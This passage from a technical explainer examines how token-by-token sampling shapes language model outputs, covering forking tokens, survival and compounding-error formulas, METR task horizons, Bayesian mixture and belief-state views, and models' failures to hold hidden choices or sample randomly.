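A change point can occur when the model writes its answer, rather than at an earlier decision. In many LastLetter rollouts, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer. AQuA and MMLU also had many change points near the end. In CoinFlip, one answer usually dominated from the first token. The stories more often shifted gradually towards an ending, and the test doesn't count gradual shifts as change points.

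A HotpotQA question shows an earlier fork. The correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most common answer at the start. At the 34th token of the base rollout, GPT-3.5 had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Greedy decoding chose "Mia", and the text went on to name Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Nearly all continuations from that token gave Mia Sara as the final answer. When the token was "Robin" instead, the outcome distribution was completely different.

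The most probable token therefore led away from the most common answer. Measuring confidence only at the end would hide this, because the final answer had a probability near 100 per cent by then, while the leading answer at the start had about 40 per cent.

Some forks occurred at less obvious places. In one maths problem, the leading answer was $3,528 if an opening bracket followed the words "weekly consumption", and $504, a seventh as much, if "by" followed them. The correct answer was $21. Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forks occurred where the base rollout contained an unlikely token, and found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point.

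### What the survival rate measures

The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis of alternative tokens. Bigelow and colleagues call a token a hazard if its outcome distribution is far from that of the token in the base rollout. With two possible answers, their threshold is a difference of about 42 percentage points in the probability of each answer. The hazard rate $h(t)$ is the total probability of hazards at position $t$.

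The paper prints the survival function as

$$S(t) = 1 - \prod_{t'=1}^{t} h(t')$$

This can't be the formula behind the results. If the hazard rate were 1 per cent at each of 160 positions, the product would be practically zero and the survival rate would be practically 1. The standard formula multiplies the chances of avoiding a hazard at each position:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \big(1-h(t')\big)$$

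With the same hazard rates, the standard formula gives a survival rate of $0.99^{160} = 0.20$. The reported survival rates, which range from 0.13 to 0.33 and decline along each text, fit this formula.

CoinFlip had a survival rate of 0.20 even though most of its outcome distributions barely changed, so this rate doesn't mean that 80 per cent of new rollouts give a different answer. The calculation follows the base rollout at every position, whereas a real rollout soon leaves it, usually through a harmless change of wording, and may never reach the later hazards. Counting the answers in rollouts from the start is enough to find how often the answer changes.

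### Uncertain tokens are not always forks

Forking Paths Analysis needs many continuations, so some researchers use the entropy of each next-token distribution as a guide instead, which takes less computation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, examined more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats, which means that one candidate token had almost all the probability. Only 20 per cent had entropy above 0.672 nats, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

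Wang and colleagues call this top 20 per cent "forking tokens". The most uncertain words included "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin a new step, while the most certain were often word endings or parts of formulas. Lowering the temperature only at the uncertain positions reduced scores much more than lowering it only at the other positions. Randomness at the uncertain positions therefore helps the model overall, but this doesn't show that each of them can change the answer.

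A model's uncertainty about the next token may be only about wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", where high entropy can wrongly suggest that the choice affects the outcome. The paper instead samples continuations from each alternative and compares their results. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens helped plan the solution and most varied only the phrasing.

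Small symbols can matter in mathematics. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a program that uses a model's confidence to choose where to branch. On one set of AIME problems, 83 per cent of its branching points fell inside or just after a key reasoning step, often at a variable, a digit or an equals sign. This figure doesn't measure how many of the branches changed an answer.

### Smoother curves from more samples

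With 30 continuations per token, chance alone can easily move an estimated probability by nine percentage points, so a jagged curve may not reflect real changes. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the movement was noise. They analysed 100 MMLU questions with two 8-billion-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They sampled 200 continuations for each plausible token, at every token for Llama and at the start of every sentence for DeepSeek. The samples totalled 1.77 billion tokens.

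As the number of samples grew, the curves became smooth except at a few forking points. For two questions, the researchers increased the number of samples to 1,000 and compared estimates from separate subsets. The differences shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample count, so quadrupling the samples roughly halved them. This is the expected pattern if the remaining variation is sampling noise.

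This revises the earlier paper's 2024 description of GPT-3.5's dynamics as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggested. Many of the small rises and falls in such curves are probably artefacts of small samples, but sharp forks remain after the noise is removed. The newer study didn't repeat the experiments on GPT-3.5, so it doesn't correct the percentages in the table. The earlier paper also found similar numbers of change points with only 10 to 20 samples, which suggests that its count of forks was less sensitive to noise than the shape of its curves.

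A smooth curve of averages can hide a token that reverses the answer. If that token has a probability of 5 per cent, it contributes only 5 percentage points to the average at its position. The survival analysis is used to find such tokens.

The smoothness also makes it possible to estimate outcomes from fewer samples. Bigelow and colleagues developed a program that finds likely forks and pools results from neighbouring positions, but not across a fork. With 30 samples at every fourth token, its estimates were about as accurate as raw estimates from 3.3 times as many samples. The gain disappeared near the largest forks, and sampling at widely spaced tokens could miss a fork altogether.

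The paper acknowledges that it covers only multiple-choice questions and two small models, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. The smoothing program's 90 per cent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 per cent of the time, so the researchers advise using its estimates without the intervals. In one DeepSeek example, the fork was the point where continuations stopped reaching an answer, rather than where they switched between answers. According to the paper, an AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

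### Do errors compound until long texts fail?

If each draw carries some risk of a mistake, a long enough text might seem certain to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made this argument for years. In the slides for a lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he pictures the correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all token sequences. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, then for an answer of $n$ tokens

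$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the chance of a correct text is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Likewise, a task of twenty steps, each with a 5 per cent risk of failure, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure, since $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. LeCun concluded that this accumulation of errors is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

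The algebra is sound, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

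Independence matters less than it may seem. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the tree of correct answers, given that all earlier tokens stayed inside it. The chain rule then gives, without any assumption of independence,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

The decline is exponential if these conditional risks stay roughly constant. If they fall quickly enough as the text grows, the product can level off well above zero. If errors make later errors more likely, the product falls faster. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which the failure rate grows by a constant factor at each step. An initial rate of 1 per cent that grows by 2 per cent per step would reach about 7 per cent at the hundredth step. The paper presents the model only as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

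### Recovery from mistakes

A program that samples from left to right can't delete a wrong statement, but later text can retract it. If only the final answer counts, a wrong step followed by "wait, that is wrong" and a correction may still lead to success. Such a step is still in LeCun's tree of correct answers, so the rate $e$ in his formula should include only errors the model never repairs.

Miranda suggests a simple alternative with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a text on track goes off with probability $e$, and a text off track returns with probability $r$. A text that starts on track is still there, or there again, after $n$ steps with probability

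$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

Even a small chance of recovery changes the result for long texts. The table assumes an error rate of 1 per cent.

| Length in steps | No recovery (%) | 1% recovery per step (%) | 10% recovery per step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 57 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 50 | 91 |

Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to systems that use an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof, but reports no results. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, assumes in its formal treatment that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption suits tasks where every output token has to be right, but is less suited to long reasoning in which the model can try several approaches.

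A model may not recover from a wrong draw. After GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia Sara", almost none of the sampled continuations returned to Robin Tunney. The narrowing of the tree doesn't prevent this, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one.

### Whether sparse forks help

Another reply to LeCun is that only a few tokens carry much risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens and the rest, with separate error rates:

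$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If errors in ordinary tokens are very rare, the chance of success depends on the number of key decisions and hardly on the length of the text. A text with twenty key decisions, each with a 5 per cent risk of error, has about a 36 per cent chance of success, whether it is 200 or 2,000 tokens long.

Long texts gain from this only if the number of key decisions, $k$, grows more slowly than the length of the text, $n$. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but they rely on a finding that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and they describe that share as stable. If the share is stable, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the decline is still exponential, though slower. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one test.

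The forks that Bigelow's teams found don't show whether LeCun's argument is right, because his formula also predicts a sharp change at a single token. Under that formula, the chance of success rises smoothly along a correct text, because fewer risky tokens remain, and drops to zero at the token where an error occurs. To test his argument, researchers need to know how success changes with the length of the work.

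### Evidence from longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long human experts take to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

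Risks could still accumulate in both models as the exponential formula describes, with a much smaller error rate in the newer one. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, a horizon of 3.5 minutes would imply a risk of 18 per cent per minute, and a horizon of 320 minutes a risk of 0.2 per cent. The measurements are evidence against LeCun's claim that the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign, unless the reinforcement learning, software tools and long written reasoning that developers have added amount to such a redesign.

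Some of the data also fit poorly with the assumption of constant risk. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. If each extra minute added the same risk, the 30-minute tasks would have been clearly harder than the 2-minute ones.

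Longer outputs can improve the result. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of only about three minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the horizons aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that written reasoning helps far more than its extra tokens hurt.

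Human working time is an imperfect measure of how many tokens or decisions a task takes. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, where an agent can run a program, see it fail and fix it. A longer horizon may therefore reflect fewer errors, better recovery or both. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks it used in the first half of 2026. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

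Results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Using OpenAI's internal data, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Real work often lacks a test that exposes a mistake soon after it happens. Without such a test, models may rarely recover from mistakes, and the risks of separate steps may add up much as LeCun's formula predicts.

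## How sampling settles what the context leaves open

In the story about the visitor, nothing before the word "spy" determines who the visitor is. The opening fits many stories, and the next-token distribution combines the words that would come next in each. Once the program draws "spy", stories about doctors and ghosts become very unlikely, and the text continues as a story about a spy.

In mathematical terms, the distribution is a mixture over hidden sources, such as the different writers who might have produced the text. Each source $s$ has its own next-token distribution, $P_s$. The mixture is

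$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{context})\, P_s(v \mid \text{context})$$

so each source's prediction counts in proportion to the probability of that source given the text so far. After a new token $v$, Bayes' rule updates these weights:

$$P(s \mid \text{context}, v) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})\, P_s(v \mid \text{context})}{P(v \mid \text{context})}$$

A source gains weight if it gave $v$ a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave $v$ a lower one.

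### Two possible writers

Suppose a text contains only the letters H and T and comes from one of two equally likely writers. Ann writes H 90 per cent of the time, and Ben writes it 10 per cent of the time. The first letter is H with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. If the program draws H, the probability that Ann is the writer rises to $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$, and the next letter is H with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

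| Text so far | Probability of Ann | Probability that the next letter is H |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| HH | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| HHH | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| HT | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A different program could toss a fair coin to choose the writer and then draw every letter from that writer's habits. It would produce HH with probability $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$, the same as the letter-by-letter program's $0.5 \times 0.82 = 0.41$. The two programs give every text the same probability, so nobody could tell from the texts alone which program had written them. The probabilities match because, when we multiply the letter-by-letter program's steps together, the numerator of each step cancels the denominator of the next.

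Each text from the letter-by-letter program looks as if one person wrote it, although the program never chooses a writer. About 17 per cent of its ten-letter texts are all H. If the program ignored the earlier letters and drew H with probability 0.5 each time, about one text in a thousand would be all H.

Each draw changes the probability of Ann, but the expected change is zero. After the first letter the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, so its average is still 0.5. If it is 0.9, the next letter moves it to 0.988 with probability 0.82 or back to 0.5 with probability 0.18, so its average is still 0.9. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The probability of an arrest in the visitor story is also a martingale.

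The expected probability of Ann stays at 0.9 only under plain sampling, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program would draw a second H with probability 0.95 instead of 0.82, which would raise the expected probability of Ann to 0.97. The texts would then settle on one writer faster than the mixture implies.

### Testing the martingale property

Do real models update in this way? Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from data in its prompt without any change to its weights. They used exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. Given $n$ observations $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ of this kind, a Bayesian model must give every future observation the same distribution:

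$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

Ann and Ben's letters satisfy this condition. Before anyone has seen a letter, the second is H with probability $0.41 + 0.09 = 0.5$, the same as the first. The condition is stricter than the averaging rule for a single future event, which any consistent set of probabilities obeys.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The model's average prediction for a patient shouldn't depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last, since it receives no new data in between. They call a change in this average an introspective hallucination.

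In their main experiment, researchers gave models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the outcomes of 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most results were within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 further tosses, more results fell outside that range. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the reference. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty about the coin also shrank too slowly as the prompt grew longer. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

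The results from Falck and colleagues are good evidence that these models don't treat the tosses purely as draws from one fixed coin. They could still fit a broader mixture of possible texts, because a text that begins with coin tosses may later follow a pattern or change the subject. Falck and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They kept the runs fairly short and removed outliers because even a small chance of leaving the task at each step adds up over a long run.

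Reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a transformer's predictions, but it would not change those of a Bayesian model of exchangeable data. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure this departure as extra log loss, which equals the accumulated Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian prediction. In their tests, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a method that copies the observed frequencies, and the difference was largest when there were few examples. They trace the order effects to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position.

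In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coin tosses. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a single text, so each answer became part of the context for the next. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the text with five answers from separate runs removed most of the drift. The researchers caution that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

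It is unclear why the probabilities settle, but one possible explanation is that the list of earlier answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty. A list such as C, A, C, C gives some indication of the probabilities behind the earlier draws, which the model doesn't otherwise receive.

### Belief states inside the network

These experiments examine only outputs, so they can't show how a network produces them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside small transformers for the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. They trained the networks on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Ann and Ben are a very simple case, with two states and no movement between them.

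A belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is this list, written as a row, and $T^{(x)}$ is a matrix with the probability of emitting token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then the list after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. For the two writers, $T^{(H)}$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula turns $(0.5, 0.5)$ into $(0.45, 0.05)$ and then, after the division, into $(0.9, 0.1)$, as before.

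A belief state can contain more information than the next-token distribution. One of the paper's examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1. A reader who starts at an unknown point gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. After seeing 01, the reader again gives them equal chances, but now knows that the next digit is the random one and that a 0 and a 1 will follow it.

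For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process with three hidden states whose possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer for every input and used linear regression to map them to belief states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The regression worked about as well on inputs it had not been fitted to. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

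Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many have identical next-token distributions. Distances between belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token distributions explained only 31 per cent. If the network discarded the differences between these states, its predictions would be worse later, when the states lead to different next-token distributions.

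These networks were tiny, with vocabularies of two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that the attention mechanism, which passes information between positions, might build up these belief states.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the work to six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these were designed by the researchers to be unlikely to appear in the language models' training data. A linear map from the network's hidden numbers explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variation in belief states at the best layer. When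 the researchers replaced the part of those numbers that encoded one belief state with values for another, the predictions moved towards those implied by the new state. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

The match to Bayesian updating was imperfect. On the paper's four main examples, the best-studied model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could predict well, and they acknowledge that another feature of the network might explain some of the results. Still, the interventions are evidence that these models use something close to a belief state when they predict simple sequences.

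That is far from showing that a language model represents a distribution over possible writers. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than a network can hold, so the network could hold only a compressed version. They also note that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences. We can therefore describe a model's output as a mixture of writers without assuming that the network contains something corresponding to each one.

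### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person in the first role would choose an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot in that role instead generates answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of possible objects.

They describe a way to check whether the chatbot settled on an object at the start. The user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one, and the user regenerates that reply. Sometimes the new reply names a different object that also fits all the answers, which would not happen if the chatbot had settled on one at the start. Getting the same object every time would not prove that it had, since one object may have nearly all the probability, and greedy decoding always gives the same reply.

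Shanahan and colleagues say that the remaining objects exist "in superposition", and apply the same term to simulacra, the characters that a chatbot might be playing. The term comes from quantum physics, but here it means only a probability distribution over the possibilities that fit the text. For example, a few polite replies could come from a patient tutor, a salesman or a spy posing as either, and later replies make some of these much less likely. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the network represents those possibilities internally.

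If the network encoded an object when the chatbot wrote "I've thought of something", the wording up to that point would determine which object it was, because the network's calculations are deterministic apart from rounding. Two games with identical wording up to then would have the same secret object, whereas a person could say the same words in both games and think of a piano in one and a cat in the other.

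A chatbot can avoid this by writing the object down. Shanahan and colleagues mention that it could do so in a monologue hidden from the user, or in coded form in the visible conversation. When it does, it draws the object at random like any other token, and every later answer can depend on that object.

### Experiments on unspoken choices

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on tasks that seem to require a hidden choice. In one task, the user tells the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a standard acknowledgement, the user asks whether it is one particular number, with 200 trials for each of the ten numbers. If the model has one number in mind and answers honestly, the rates at which it says "yes" to each number must sum to 1.

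The sum was exactly 0 for seven models and at most about 0.2 for another five. These models nearly always answered "no", whatever the number. Among the rest, "yes" was most common for 7. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that post-trained models also name 7 most often when openly asked for a number up to 10. People often choose 7 too. In four surveys with a total of 1,770 respondents, 28 per cent chose it from the range 0 to 9.

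Huang and colleagues conclude that the models never commit to a number, but the sum of a model's "yes" probabilities can't settle this. A model could perfectly predict honest human players without storing a number. If 30 per cent of players chose 7, it would answer "yes" to 7 with probability 0.3, and its ten probabilities would still sum to 1. A sum near one therefore doesn't show that a model has stored a choice, though a sum near zero does show that it simulates an honest player poorly. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.09 for the numbers 1 to 10, but 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so its sum near one was probably a coincidence.

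A longer game used 60 objects and up to 250 questions about their size, weight and other properties. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, on average after 41 questions. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5 per cent of trials. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a stored object. In a control experiment, they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings. It still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of trials, which suggests that the lack of a stored object is only part of the explanation.

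Consistent answers in twenty questions do not prove that a model has chosen a word. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of the game in which the model loses as soon as an answer contradicts the earlier ones. A model can win by keeping track of which words remain possible, without ever choosing one.

The last task is a magic trick in which the user asks the model to think of four numbers. The user then tells it to copy, move and remove numbers, and to set one aside. At the end, the model has to name the last number left and the one it set aside, and the steps guarantee that these are the same.

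| Model | Sum of "yes" rates for 1 to 10 | Magic trick correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.980 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.195 | 26.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.005 | 90.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 | 100 |

The three models at the bottom are reasoning models, which can write out four numbers in their hidden reasoning and work through the steps. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to write out its steps raised its score from 2.7 to 32 per cent. A model can also be correct without tracking anything, by answering 7 to both questions. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved a 7.

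Huang and colleagues regard written reasoning as a way around the problem, because it puts the choice into the context. But if the user can't see the reasoning, a number written there still works as a secret choice, provided the software keeps the reasoning in the context for later turns. The number-guessing game gave the reasoning models little chance to record a number this way. The acknowledgement had the same wording in every trial and apparently came from a script, so the models could start reasoning only after the user had asked about a particular number. The results therefore don't show how a reasoning model would do if it could write down a number at the start.

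Evidence also suggests that networks compute information about later tokens before generating them. The belief states in small transformers contain such information. Pal and colleagues (2023), cited by Shai and colleagues, found information about several future tokens in single hidden states of models trained on ordinary text. A network could use this information to prepare an ending before writing the words that lead to it. But it can also encode the likely endings without settling on one, so looking ahead is compatible with a mixture of possible continuations.

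Later positions in a transformer can use what the network computed at earlier ones, so a model could in principle store an object chosen by a fixed rule. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far in attributing the lack of hidden choices to the transformer's basic design. Their experiments show that models from 2024 and early 2025 rarely behaved as if they had stored such an object.

### When a draw is not evidence

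The visitor exists only in the story, so the draw can decide who the visitor is. But a real restaurant's menu doesn't depend on what a chatbot writes. If the chatbot doesn't have the menu and draws "cheeseburgers", the draw provides no information about the menu, but "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" is now part of the chatbot's context. The people who wrote such sentences in the training texts had usually seen the menu, so a model trained on those texts will treat its own guess as evidence.

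*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is in box 1. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then applies the same inference to its own choice and assigns probability 1 to having picked the prize, although it is wrong half the time.

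The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which researchers write with the operator "do". If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ is the box the model picked,

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

so the choice of a box leaves the probabilities at one half. Opening the box and seeing what is inside then changes them. Only observations from outside count as evidence about hidden facts.

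Suppose a model is in a conversation with a person who is equally likely to be Ann or Ben. Ann writes H 90% of the time and T otherwise, and Ben does the reverse. The model writes the first letter for the person, an H, and the person then types a T. Only the T is evidence about who is typing, so the correct probability of Ann is 0.1. A model that also counts its own H as evidence gets 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the effect with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model imitates an expert who plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Each machine starts with a 0.2 probability of being the best. If the model plays machine 3 and treats that choice as the expert's, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 0.6 before the result is known. A loss then lowers it only to 0.33,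 still higher than at the start. If the model instead treats the choice as its own, the loss lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.08.

The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it stayed with a poor machine in two of the three runs, in one case playing it 19 times and winning only 5 rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run. Three runs are too few to measure how often the problem occurs, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

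A model with this problem can still satisfy the martingale property. In the example with the boxes, half of all rollouts end with all the probability on box 1 and half with all of it on box 2, so the average probability for each box correctly stays at one half even though the model is overconfident in every rollout. Low temperature would make the problem worse if the model slightly favoured one box, because most rollouts would then end with all the probability on that box.

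Ortega and colleagues say that this effect is small when observations contain plenty of information about the hidden facts, since the model's own guesses then add little. It is larger when the context is ambiguous and the model can't get more information. They illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that switches from cheeseburgers to tacos when the user corrects it, then goes back to cheeseburgers when the user asks again. GPT-3.5's switch to Mia Sara once "Mia" was in the text may be a real example.

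A language model could learn to avoid the error if its training distinguished its own tokens from other people's. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose its own actions during training, while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each point. The training program adjusts the model's probabilities towards the expert's action but keeps the model's action in the context. Ordinary text can't provide these demonstrations because it records only what its writers did, not what they would have done after someone else's mistake.

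The 2021 paper came before most of today's post-training. Chat formats now mark which turns the model wrote, and reinforcement learning trains models on the consequences of their own outputs. Both could teach a model to give its earlier statements less weight. Reasoning models correct themselves mid-answer, which suggests that they learn this to some extent, but doesn't show how much of the error it removes. Search results and user replies help more directly, because those tokens come from outside the model and can be genuine evidence.

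## Whether simulated frequencies match real ones

A model that can't see a restaurant's menu may still know how often items appear on menus in general. If 60 per cent of similar restaurants serve cheeseburgers, and the model puts cheeseburgers on the menu in about 600 of 1,000 rollouts, it has the frequency right, even though it is wrong about many individual restaurants.

A language model can get a frequency right in several senses. For a fair coin, it can state that the probability of heads is 50 per cent, assign "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each in its next-token distribution, or produce heads in about 500 of a thousand rollouts.

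A model could state the right probability every time and still answer "heads" to every request for a coin toss. The probabilities a model assigns to outcomes match the frequencies it produces if each outcome is a single token and the program samples from the unmodified probabilities. They can differ if the decoding rule changes the distribution or if the outcome depends on many tokens. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that the actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the probability of that token doesn't show how often the model will go left. Reasoning models may also settle on a number in their written working. By the time they give the answer, that number can have a probability near 1, whatever its chances were at the start.

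### Coins, dice and random numbers

Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked Gemini and Qwen models for one random value in each of 1,024 separate calls. In their reasoning, the models described the requested distribution correctly, but they chose certain numbers, such as 7 and 42, and values near the middle of the range too often. For four models and three distributions, the researchers calculated the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the model had sampled correctly. It was below $10^{-41}$ in every case.

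With that many draws, a statistical test detects even small errors, so their size matters more than whether the test detects them. In another experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. It chose server C in 70.0 per cent of calls, B in 29.7 per cent, and A and D almost never. An attacker who always targeted D would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent against a uniform choice.

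The order of the options can affect a model's choices as much as their meaning does. When Gu and colleagues listed the options as left, right, up, down and fire, the model mostly picked "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it mostly picked "left" and "right". Higher temperatures brought the frequencies closer to the target, but they did not match it at any temperature up to 10, and many answers were unusable at the highest temperatures.

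Separate calls are a hard test because the model receives the same prompt each time and can't compensate for earlier answers. The frequencies match only if the outcome distribution for that one prompt is right. When the researchers included all the earlier draws in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced digits with roughly equal frequencies. However, the draws weren't independent, because the model tended to avoid values it had just given, whereas a fair die often repeats itself.

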